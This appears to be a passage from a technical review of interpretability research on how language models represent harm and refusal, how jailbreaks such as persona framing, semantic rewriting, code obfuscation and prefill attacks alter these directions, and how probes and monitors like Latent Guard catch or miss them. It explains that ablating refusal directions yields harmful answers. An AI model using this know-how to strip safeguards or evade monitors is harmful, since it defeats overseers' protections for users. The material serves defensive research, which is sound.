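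Kim and colleagues found that ablation affected much more than refusal. The models' ratings of how far chatbots have minds rose by about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their belief in God rose by about 2.9. Hardly any of the 260 harmful prompts used to extract the direction concerned machine minds. Performance on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs did not change significantly. Kim and colleagues treat the ablated model as an approximation of one without safety training, and conclude that safety training suppresses claims about non-human minds. But the direction could also represent something broader, such as caution about contested claims, in which case ablating it would remove more than safety training added.

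### Separating harmfulness from refusal

If a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, researchers can't distinguish a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, because harmfulness and refusal always occur together. To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The requests were plainly worded, without jailbreaks. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

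Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens. The model has processed the entire request by both positions. But when the researchers deleted the template tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that something important for refusal happens between the two positions.

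At each position they computed the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests, $c_{\text{refused}}$, and for answered harmless ones, $c_{\text{answered}}$. They then checked which centre the mistakes were closer to, for instance with a difference in cosine similarity:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, c_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h, c_{\text{answered}}).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When $s$ is positive, the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests.

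| Token position | Harmful requests the model answered | Harmless requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | closer to refused harmful requests | closer to answered harmless requests |
| Last token of the whole prompt | closer to answered harmless requests | closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. Zhao and colleagues also checked the positions in between and a few earlier ones. The last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of mistake, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

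*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The later position might also represent harmfulness, and the model might misjudge the requests it handles wrongly. To test this, the researchers took the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last request token as a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering could not distinguish them.

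Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" task. They described a user's request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer was thus a word of agreement for a harmful request and a word associated with refusal for a harmless one. For a request about making a cake, the unmodified model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the unmodified model answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

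The refusal direction thus produced "No" regardless of the request, even when "No" meant that building a bomb was harmless. The harmfulness direction changed the answer in the way a different judgement of harm would. This difference in their effects is better evidence that the two directions are distinct than their small cosine similarity is.

The test shows less clearly what the refusal direction does. In the discussion below *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a commenter pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. The authors replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words it learned to use for refusing. It remains an open question whether models have any further representation of declining.

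### How far the reading depends on where researchers take it

Zhao and colleagues take their harmfulness direction from the last token of the request, which varies between prompts, unlike the template tokens. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at that position in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the final token explained the readings. After the study subtracted the average reading for each final token, the remaining variation still correlated between models trained on the same data recipe (mean 0.74 across 21 recipes), so the readings also reflected something besides the final token. A harmfulness direction from this position therefore needs testing on prompts that end in the same token.

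Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of reading activations in four small chat models. One used the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did, and the other took the largest value of each entry in the vector across the prompt's tokens. At the same layer, the resulting directions were about 73° apart (cosine similarity 0.29). Each still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to activations read the other way. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the direction the model uses, since two very different directions can both achieve it.

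These measurements are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that harm and refusal can diverge. Llorente-Saguer also found that removing the refusal direction from the models' weights changed the AUROC for harm detection by at most 0.003. But the measurements don't show whether the harm and refusal readings reflect separate features or the same feature measured in two ways.

A small cosine similarity can also result from the choice of prompts. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) first took a similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction as evidence that refusal relied on a separate feature, then retracted the claim. Many of the refused prompts in the data were harmless but contained alarming words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, so the supposed refusal direction partly reflected those words. When Kwon varied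 harm and alarming words separately, harm affected refusal much more.

### Latent Guard

If a model represents a request as harmful even when answering it, a monitor could use that representation to catch the mistake. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard that classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the last request token is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate eight-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content.

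Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard detected 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks that succeeded against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. These requests were all harmful, so the figures don't measure false alarms. Latent Guard also recognised harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused well. It kept working after the researchers retrained the models to accept harmful requests, because the retraining barely changed the activations it uses.

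Llorente-Saguer later found the opposite ranking on plain English requests with no attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Latent Guard caught 58% of harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 caught 93%. A monitor based on a model's own activations may have an advantage when persuasive wording misleads an outside classifier, but not when the request is plain. The gap on persuasive requests is large, but it comes from one attack method and one model.

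### One direction or many

Difference in means can return only one direction for each pair of prompt sets, so it can't show whether others would work too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions by their effects. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step to reduce a combined error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}.$$

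The first term is small if ablating the vector makes the model answer harmful requests, and the second is small if adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The last term penalises any change ablation makes to the answers to harmless requests. The directions found this way worked about as well as those found by difference in means, or better, and lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone with basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ contains every combination

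$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero. With $b_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, for example, the cone includes (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The effect was uneven, and the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

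The basis directions are at right angles, but this doesn't make them separate mechanisms. Removing one leaves the projection on the other unchanged at that layer, yet a later layer may use the first to compute the second. This is what happened when the researchers ablated a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. The activations' similarity to the difference in means fell in later layers, and the same was true in reverse. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which directions $a$ and $b$ are independent if ablating either leaves the activations' similarity to the other unchanged at every layer:

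$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, a\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } b}, a\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, b\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } a}, b\big).$$

They found several directions that approximately met this standard and affected refusal more than random directions did, though each new one was generally weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together produced more harmful answers than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

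It is less certain that the model ordinarily uses all these directions. The search rewarded vectors for reproducing answers and refusals that the researchers had generated with the difference-in-means direction, so it favoured directions with similar effects. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised text to suppress one of the independent directions, and the text jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that prompts can affect the direction. But the researchers also optimised the text to make the model agree, so suppressing the direction may not have caused the jailbreaks.

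In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The categories included crime, hate speech, questions with missing information, tasks the model cannot do, and requests that treat it as a person. In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

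Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often a model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. This is partly because the main comparison used strengths at which the models refused almost everything, so differences between directions would be hard to see. Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off at weaker settings, although some categories took effect more gradually. The directions did differ in the kind of refusal they produced. Some led the model to mention the law or safety, and others led it to say that it had no body or didn't understand.

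Differences between the categories were clearer under ablation. In a test that pooled harmful requests from all sources, ablating most single-category directions removed less than a quarter of refusals. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70 to 87%, depending on the model. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small set of features active across many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few.

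A shared core can produce these numbers. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, all equally long and at right angles. Any two category directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Ablating one of them removes only half of the shared part, so many refusals could survive. Averaging all 11 directions leaves little of the category-specific parts, so the average has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the shared part, and ablating it removes about 92% of that part.

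So Arditi and colleagues can be right that one direction controls most refusals of harmful requests, and their critics can also be right that refusal has more internal structure. Averaging over varied harmful prompts emphasises what those prompts share. Researchers find the remaining structure when they study other reasons for refusing or ablate more than one direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* obtained harmful answers to 65% of requests by ablating the difference-in-means direction, and to 96% by ablating five directions found with another method.

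The size of the shared part is uncertain. Joad and colleagues report that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30 to 50% of refusals made for other reasons intact. But in their pooled test, the general safety direction removed only 2 to 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

Harmfulness has a similar structure. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* found that categories of harm occupy a shared, organised region of activation space rather than converging on one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did.

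### Detecting harm without restoring refusal

A monitor only has to read a direction, but a defence that repairs failures has to use it to change the model's behaviour. Kwon compared these two uses under a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes a compliant opening for the model's reply and lets the model continue. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main model in the study, the attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe on the last token of the prompt still flagged every attacked harmful request and none of the harmless ones.

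The attack could not have defeated this probe, because it adds words to the reply, and the model computes its activations on the prompt before it reaches the reply. The perfect score therefore shows only that the probe could tell AdvBench requests from Alpaca instructions. On harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, it raised false alarms 12% of the time. Harmful prompts worded differently from its training data received an average score of 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench. Adding a second source of harmful prompts to the training data made the probe more sensitive but raised the false alarm rate on the dangerous-sounding harmless prompts to 64%. Attacks that rewrite the prompt can also change the activations that a probe at this position uses.

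Still, the attacked model complied with requests that its activations clearly marked as harmful. Kwon tried to restore refusal by adding the harmfulness direction back at several layers and strengths. Every setting that raised refusals of harmful requests also raised refusals of harmless ones. The best setting restored 83% of refusals but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests. In further experiments on the same model, Kwon changed where to intervene and what to add.

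| Change made during the attack | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmfulness direction at all tokens | 58% | 40% | – |
| Add harmfulness direction at reply tokens only | 48% | 12% | 14% (random directions) |
| Replace the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful prompts | 100% | – | 100% (average for harmless prompts) |
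| Add the average difference between refusing and complying replies | 74% | 18% | 0% (random direction) |

Adding the direction everywhere also makes the model represent harmless prompts as harmful. Restricting the change to the reply avoids much of this, but only within a narrow range of strengths. Increasing the strength by half raised refusals of harmless requests to 28%, and doubling it made the model stop producing coherent text.

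Kwon found that replacing the whole activation restored refusal completely, but activations from harmless prompts worked just as well. The replacement therefore worked by disrupting the attack rather than by adding information about harm. A direction measured in the model's response, the difference between refusing and complying replies, did much better than its control and added few refusals of harmless requests. Some vectors can therefore repair this failure, though not the one that best detected harm.

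Kwon also looked for a direction that marks the model's decision to refuse or answer. Under a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29, so both groups consisted of harmful requests under the same attack. The best single direction distinguished the groups with an AUROC of 0.73, while a probe using the full activation reached about 0.85. Adding the difference between the groups' mean activations, at any strength tested, restored no refusals under the full attack. These figures are rough because they come from only 70 requests, and in SmolLM2, another small model, one direction did as well as the full probe.

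A causal claim about a direction should specify the intervention, including its strength and the layers and tokens it affected. It also needs a control intervention of the same size and a measurement of how the intervention changed responses to harmless requests. If steering fails, the model may still use the property through several directions at once or at a different point in the text.

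## How successful jailbreaks change these directions

If a model refuses by first representing a request as harmful and then activating a refusal direction, a jailbreak could interfere with either step. Successful attacks would share an internal signature only if they interfered in the same way. In *HARC* (July 2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues looked for such a signature by measuring the harmfulness and refusal directions on three kinds of successful attack.

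They computed the directions from 300 harmful AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Like Zhao and colleagues, they took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the template tokens after it. Their main results come from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of layer matters because the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate most clearly in layers 20 to 28.

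### Three attacks, three patterns

The first attack, DAN, uses persona framing, which tells the model to play a character that has no rules. The second, PAIR, uses semantic rewriting, in which another model rephrases the request until it gets an answer. The third, CodeAttack, hides the request inside a programming task.

| Prompts | Harm, end of prompt | Refusal, end of prompt | Both, during the reply |
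|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | high | high | high |
| Persona framing, successful | high | low | high |
| Semantic rewriting, successful | below zero | high | high |
| Code obfuscation, successful | low | low | moderate |
| Harmless requests | low | low | low |

Chua and colleagues list among their contributions the finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. The result for semantic rewriting contradicts this, because the refusal direction was active and the harmfulness direction was suppressed. They are more accurate in the abstract, where they write that attacks suppress one direction or the other. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that activating the refusal direction is enough to cause a refusal. Perhaps the activation was too weak, or the model refuses only when both directions are active.

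No threshold on a single direction detects all three attacks. Flagging low refusal readings would miss semantic rewriting and wrongly flag harmless requests. Flagging high harm readings would miss two of the attacks and also flag plain harmful requests that the model already refuses. Flagging a mismatch between the two readings would catch persona framing and semantic rewriting. But code obfuscation produces almost the same readings as harmless requests, so no rule based only on these two readings at the end of the prompt could reliably catch it.

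The patterns may also depend on the model. In one part of their appendix, Chua and colleagues report that persona framing and semantic rewriting had moderate to high readings on both directions in Qwen-2.5-7B. In another part, however, they report that semantic rewriting pushed the harm reading below zero in both models. Code obfuscation overlapped with harmless prompts in both models.

A larger problem is that the comparison has no failed attacks, so each pattern may mark a type of attack rather than its success.

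### Harm recognition returns during the answer

The last column of the table uses two further directions, which Chua and colleagues computed from the model's replies. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers. To get harmful answers to plain requests, they ablated the refusal direction. The new directions, before scaling to unit length, are

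$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}} = \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The harm reading was high once the model was writing its answer, even when semantic rewriting had hidden the harm in the prompt. Requests disguised with code obfuscation also became distinguishable from harmless ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to change its answer.

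This makes sense because the model processes its own reply as it generates it, and the answer is still recognizable when the prompt is disguised. However, the harmful and harmless answers also differed in subject, so the direction may partly represent topics such as weapons.

The high refusal readings are harder to explain. The refusal direction for replies points from harmful answers towards refusals, so a successful attack should score low on it. The readings may be high because Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of attack at the token where its reading peaked, which favours high values. They also report that code obfuscation produced negative refusal readings in Llama's late layers, although their main plot shows a moderate positive one. Someone monitoring a model would not know in advance which token to use. The next section covers this timing problem.

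### Training the two directions to activate together

If an attack works by separating harm from refusal, training a model to activate both together should make it harder to attack. Chua and colleagues did this with a method they call HARC, for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

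$$L = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

A persona prompt with readings of 0.6 and −0.1 would have a penalty of 0 + 0.6, and training would push its refusal reading up. For harmless prompts, any reading above zero adds to the penalty. A matching penalty applies to the replies. Two other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

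The average harmfulness of replies across four attacks fell from 0.43 to 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 in Qwen-2.5-7B. These numbers are average ratings by GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, though Chua and colleagues call them attack success rates. General ability barely changed. They also trained versions without some of the terms to see which parts of the training mattered.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic rewriting | Persuasion | Code obfuscation | Harmless requests refused |
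|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 10.9% |
| Trained without coupling | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 6.5% |
| Coupling on prompts only | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 3.9% |
| Coupling on replies only | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 7.8% |
| Coupling on both | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 3.5% |

In Llama, ordinary refusal training produced most of the improvement, lowering the average for these three attacks from 0.49 to 0.23. Coupling lowered it further to 0.12. In Qwen, refusal training and coupling each produced about half of the improvement. Coupling on both prompts and replies was no better against attacks than coupling on only one, but it gave the fewest refusals of harmless requests.

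Code obfuscation remained the hardest attack to stop. After training, activations for these prompts still clustered with those for harmless prompts, which fits the explanation that coupling can only strengthen an existing harm signal. Code obfuscation scored lowest with coupling on replies, where such a signal does appear, but the differences are small for a test of 100 prompts. Chua and colleagues also found that someone able to retrain the model could undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples. They did not test attacks designed to get around the coupling.

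### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether jailbreaks have a common mechanism. The case in favour comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, who collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts and studied seven chat models. For each effective type $j$, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change in activation when the jailbreak is added to a request:

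$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h(x \text{ with jailbreak } j) - h(x)\big).$$

They measured $h$ at the end of the instruction in a middle layer. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different types of jailbreak had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. These vectors included ones for attacks that look nothing alike, such as role-play and strings of nonsense characters found by computer search.

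Similarities of this size are weaker evidence than they seem, because every vector subtracts the same plain requests. Suppose the average activations for two jailbreaks and for the plain requests are $a$, $b$ and $m$, all of the same length and at right angles to each other. The jailbreaks then have nothing in common, but

$$\cos(a-m,\; b-m) = \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert m\rVert \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\lVert m\rVert} = 0.5.$$

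Ball and colleagues included a control vector for translating the requests into Italian, which is not an effective jailbreak. It subtracts the same requests as the other vectors, and its similarity to those vectors was markedly lower. But a translated request keeps its meaning, so $a$ would be close to $m$ and the shared part would mostly cancel. Elaborate jailbreaks that fail would be a better control.

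The stronger evidence comes from steering. Ball and colleagues subtracted vectors from the activations on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded, including vectors computed from other types of jailbreak. They then repeated this with the harmfulness direction removed from each vector. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded, starting from 100%.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness |
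|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |

The jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all of the attacks, usually by producing a direct refusal. A random vector stopped 20% to 40% of them, sometimes by making the model ramble. Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors made them much less effective in every model except MPT, though still better than random vectors. Many jailbreaks therefore seem to work in large part by weakening the model's representation of harm, and partly by some other means.

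How much a jailbreak lowered the harm reading did not predict how often it worked. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered the reading more than almost any other method, but succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. A persona attack that changed the reading relatively little in Qwen succeeded on 96%.

The steering results also don't show how each jailbreak worked. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activations towards those of plain requests, which the model refuses, so it could restore refusal regardless of how the jailbreak had removed it. Steering also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, so some of Qwen's perfect result may come from damage to the model.

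### Probes trained on success and failure

Kirch and colleagues argue against a shared mechanism for jailbreaks. Their probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, which is a more suitable target than that of the jailbreak vectors. The dataset has 10,800 jailbreak attempts, and the probes use only activations at the last token of the prompt. When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, probes that averaged activations over all layers were more than 80% accurate in three of the five models and at least 70% accurate in the other two.

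Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful jailbreak methods out of the probes' training data in turn. The probes' average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and some probes did worse than guessing. An earlier version of the study, which covered only Gemma-7B, includes exact figures.

| Probe on Gemma-7B | Known attack methods | Method left out of training |
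|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 64% |
| Small neural network | 87% | 59% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features, but part of the drop in the probes' accuracy on new methods could have a simpler cause. In the Gemma data, one method succeeded 83% of the time, while the median method succeeded 4% of the time, so recognising the method helps a lot in predicting the outcome. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of prompts from a method that works 80% of the time and one that works 20% of the time. A probe that recognises only the method is right 80% of the time. On a new method with as many successes as failures, it can do no better than chance. Ruling out this explanation would require measuring the probes' accuracy within each known method.

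Either way, the result counts against using such probes to predict whether new attacks will succeed. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a common feature could still exist, because their probes may have been unable to find it. The exception was the Mistral model, where probes did consistently better on unseen attack methods. Kirch and colleagues describe this model as having no explicit safety training, so its probes may have been predicting something other than whether an attack bypassed a refusal.

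They also tested whether the model uses the features the probes found. In the Gemma experiments, shifting activations toward what the neural-network probe associated with successful jailbreaks raised the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 74%. Shifting them along the linear probe's direction raised it only to 26%. Neither change affected the model's score on a knowledge test. These results suggest that the features that make jailbreaks succeed may not lie along a single direction, and that a probe that transfers poorly to new attacks can still have learned something causal.

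The two studies are compatible if jailbreaks start differently and have similar effects later on. Work on the model's components fits this picture. He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, studied seven attack strategies on five models and found one general pattern: jailbreaks strengthen components that favour agreement and weaken those that favour refusal. They scored each component, such as an attention head, by how much its output $o_c$ favours a typical refusing word over a typical agreeing one:

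$$\text{score}_c = o_c \cdot u_{\text{refuse}} - o_c \cdot u_{\text{agree}},$$

where each $u$ is the vector that the model uses to compute a word's score in the output. A component that pushes towards "Sorry" has a positive score, and one that pushes towards "Sure" has a negative score.

He and colleagues also report that changes in these components correlate strongly with how far an attack shifts a probe's classification of a harmful prompt toward safe. But any attack that gets the model to open with agreement must make agreeing words more likely than refusing ones. Since the components were chosen for their effect on those words, we should expect them to show a common pattern across attacks, and we can learn little from it about how different attacks produce it.

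### Secondary directions for role-play and hypothetical framing

Some of the differences between attacks come from particular words in the prompt. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced these differences by training Llama 3.1 8B to refuse several known jailbreaks and studying how its activations changed. The training lowered the average harmfulness score of the model's replies to the attacks from 0.65 to 0.05.

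For each layer, they found the matrix $W$ and constant $b$ that best predict the activation after training from the activation $x$ before it:

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx Wx + b.$$

If training changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W - I$ describes the change that depends on the input. Singular value decomposition splits this change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. For example, if training doubled the first entry of a two-entry vector and left the second alone, the only direction of change would be (1, 0).

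The largest direction predicted refusal well in later layers. Pan and colleagues used relevance propagation to see which words activated each direction. This method works backwards through the network to calculate how much each input contributed to a result. They then measured how much each direction in layer 14 contributed to the main refusal direction in layer 25.

| Direction in layer 14, by size | Words that activate it most | Contribution to refusal in layer 25 |
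|---|---|---|
| 1st | words for the harmful subject | 0.517 |
| 2nd | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5th | the name ChatGPT, common in role-play attacks | 0.094 |
| 6th | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

Hypothetical framing weakened the refusal signal. Signs of role-play strengthened it, presumably because the model had learned during training that such prompts were attacks. The word lists come from one prompt that the researchers wrote, so the labels are tentative.

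The sixth direction responds to prompts that set up an imaginary scene and ask the model to begin its reply cheerfully, as PAIR prompts often do. An intervention supports this interpretation. When Pan and colleagues removed the direction, the model lost its learned ability to refuse PAIR prompts but still refused other attacks. Removing the main refusal direction eliminated all of the trained model's refusals.

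Some refusals therefore depended on the style of an attack as well as on the harm in the request. Pan and colleagues confirmed this by having another model reword attacks to avoid the words that contributed most to refusal. After the target model had trained on 160 examples of these attacks, 30% of them still succeeded, compared with at most 5% for the four other attacks in the test.

This study compares the same model before and after safety training, so unlike the others in this section, it isolates what the training added. But the secondary directions reflect the jailbreaks in the training data, and a model trained on different attacks might not have them. A detector based on them might recognise only familiar styles of attack.

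### Pathways instead of directions

Successful jailbreaks may be marked by how information moves through the network rather than by the activations at any one point. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat in another July study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how strongly each one influenced others. To get the features, they trained transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP step does.

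They drew one graph for a harmless prompt and another for an attack, and compared the two. The strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its links. Their measure of "path rerouting" takes the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and averages the relative change in each:

$$R = \frac{\lvert A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{harmless}}\rvert}{A_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

A path made of two links with strengths 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If the attack cuts the second link to 0.1, the path's strength falls to 0.05 and its change is 0.75.

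| Measure | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.010 |
| Overall difference between graphs | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| New features in the attack graph | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Suppressed features | −0.127 | 0.503 |

Running four tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For path rerouting this gives 0.040, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

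The small sample is a more serious weakness than the number of tests. Only four attacks succeeded across 30 prompt pairs, so a single wrong label could change the result. The labels are open to doubt, because at least two of the four "successful" replies began with cautious phrases and the experiment generated only ten tokens of each. Wagle and colleagues state, however, that longer versions of the replies went on to give technical content.

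All four successful attacks also moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a related idea. Among the 11 attacks of this kind, every success had a rerouting score of at least 0.88 and every failure scored 0.67 or less. However, Wagle and colleagues chose the group and the dividing line after seeing the results. Prefix, persona and other direct attacks all failed, so the data can't show whether successful attacks of those types would also have high rerouting scores.

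Two attempts to extend the result did not support it. The main analysis covered only the first six of the model's 32 layers. When Wagle and colleagues included the first 16, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258). They attribute this to transcoders that approximated some of the added layers poorly. But the transcoders also did poorly on two of the original six layers, capturing only 21% of the variation in one and 44% in the other.

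They also ran 500 new pairs in which the harmless prompt and the attack had unrelated topics. The two graphs in each pair shared almost no features, and the rerouting score was exactly zero for every pair, including the 42 whose attacks succeeded. The measure therefore needs a harmless prompt closely related to the attack, which a monitor for real conversations wouldn't have.

Finally, Wagle and colleagues tried to reverse each of the four successful attacks by switching off the three features it had activated most strongly, but the model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. They take this as a sign that the attacks work through many features at once. However, they intervened on features, which left the rerouted paths largely untested. A direct test would be to restore those paths to their strength on the harmless prompt and see whether the model then refuses.

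## Locating the moment at which refusal fails

A monitor has to read activations at particular tokens, and a signal that is strong at one token may be gone a few tokens later. Researchers have looked for the failure of refusal at six points:

- while the model reads the request
- at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the first word of its output
- at the first word of its reasoning, if it reasons before answering
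- during the reasoning
- at the end of the reasoning, where the model turns to its answer
- during the answer, where Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm can return too late to prevent it

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) that a chat model without written reasoning has to decide at the boundary between the prompt and its reply, because its first words already refuse or comply. A reasoning model could decide anywhere in its chain of thought, which may run to dozens of sentences.

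### When a signal changes and when the outcome is settled

"The moment refusal fails" can mean the token at which an internal signal changes, or the point after which the model will almost certainly comply. A probe can find a change in a signal. To find the point at which the outcome is settled, researchers use resampling: they stop the model after a given sentence, keep everything it has written so far, and let it finish many times. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used this method to study when models commit to deceiving someone. For refusal, the estimated probability of compliance after sentence $k$ is

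$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_j,$$

where $M$ is the number of continuations and $y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ complies and 0 if it refuses. In an invented example with 50 continuations from each point, the results might look like this.

| Text kept | Probe's refusal score | Continuations that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.8 | 20 of 50 |
| Prompt and first sentence of reasoning | 0.8 | 46 of 50 |
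| Prompt and all the reasoning | 0.8 | 48 of 50 |
| The same, plus the marker that ends the reasoning | 0.2 | 48 of 50 |

The probe's score drops at the end of the reasoning, but the outcome was nearly settled after the first sentence. A monitor that waited for the drop would still raise an alarm before the answer, although it would be wrong to explain the failure as happening at the drop.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, and small samples give noisy estimates. With 50 continuations and a probability near one half, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.10. Merrill and Srivastava therefore count only jumps of more than 0.3 as commitments. With 10 continuations, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.22.

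A high estimate may also fall again later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, uses a stricter rule. It sets $A_j = 1$ if the model gives the correct answer when asked for it directly at point $j$, and defines commitment as

$$k^* = \min\{k : A_j = 1 \text{ for every tested } j \ge k\}.$$

The models could often answer correctly from the prompt alone, but they became less able to answer correctly as their reasoning went on, and they settled on the correct answer only near the end. An early correct answer therefore did not show that the model's answer was already fixed.

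### Harm that a probe misses by the last token

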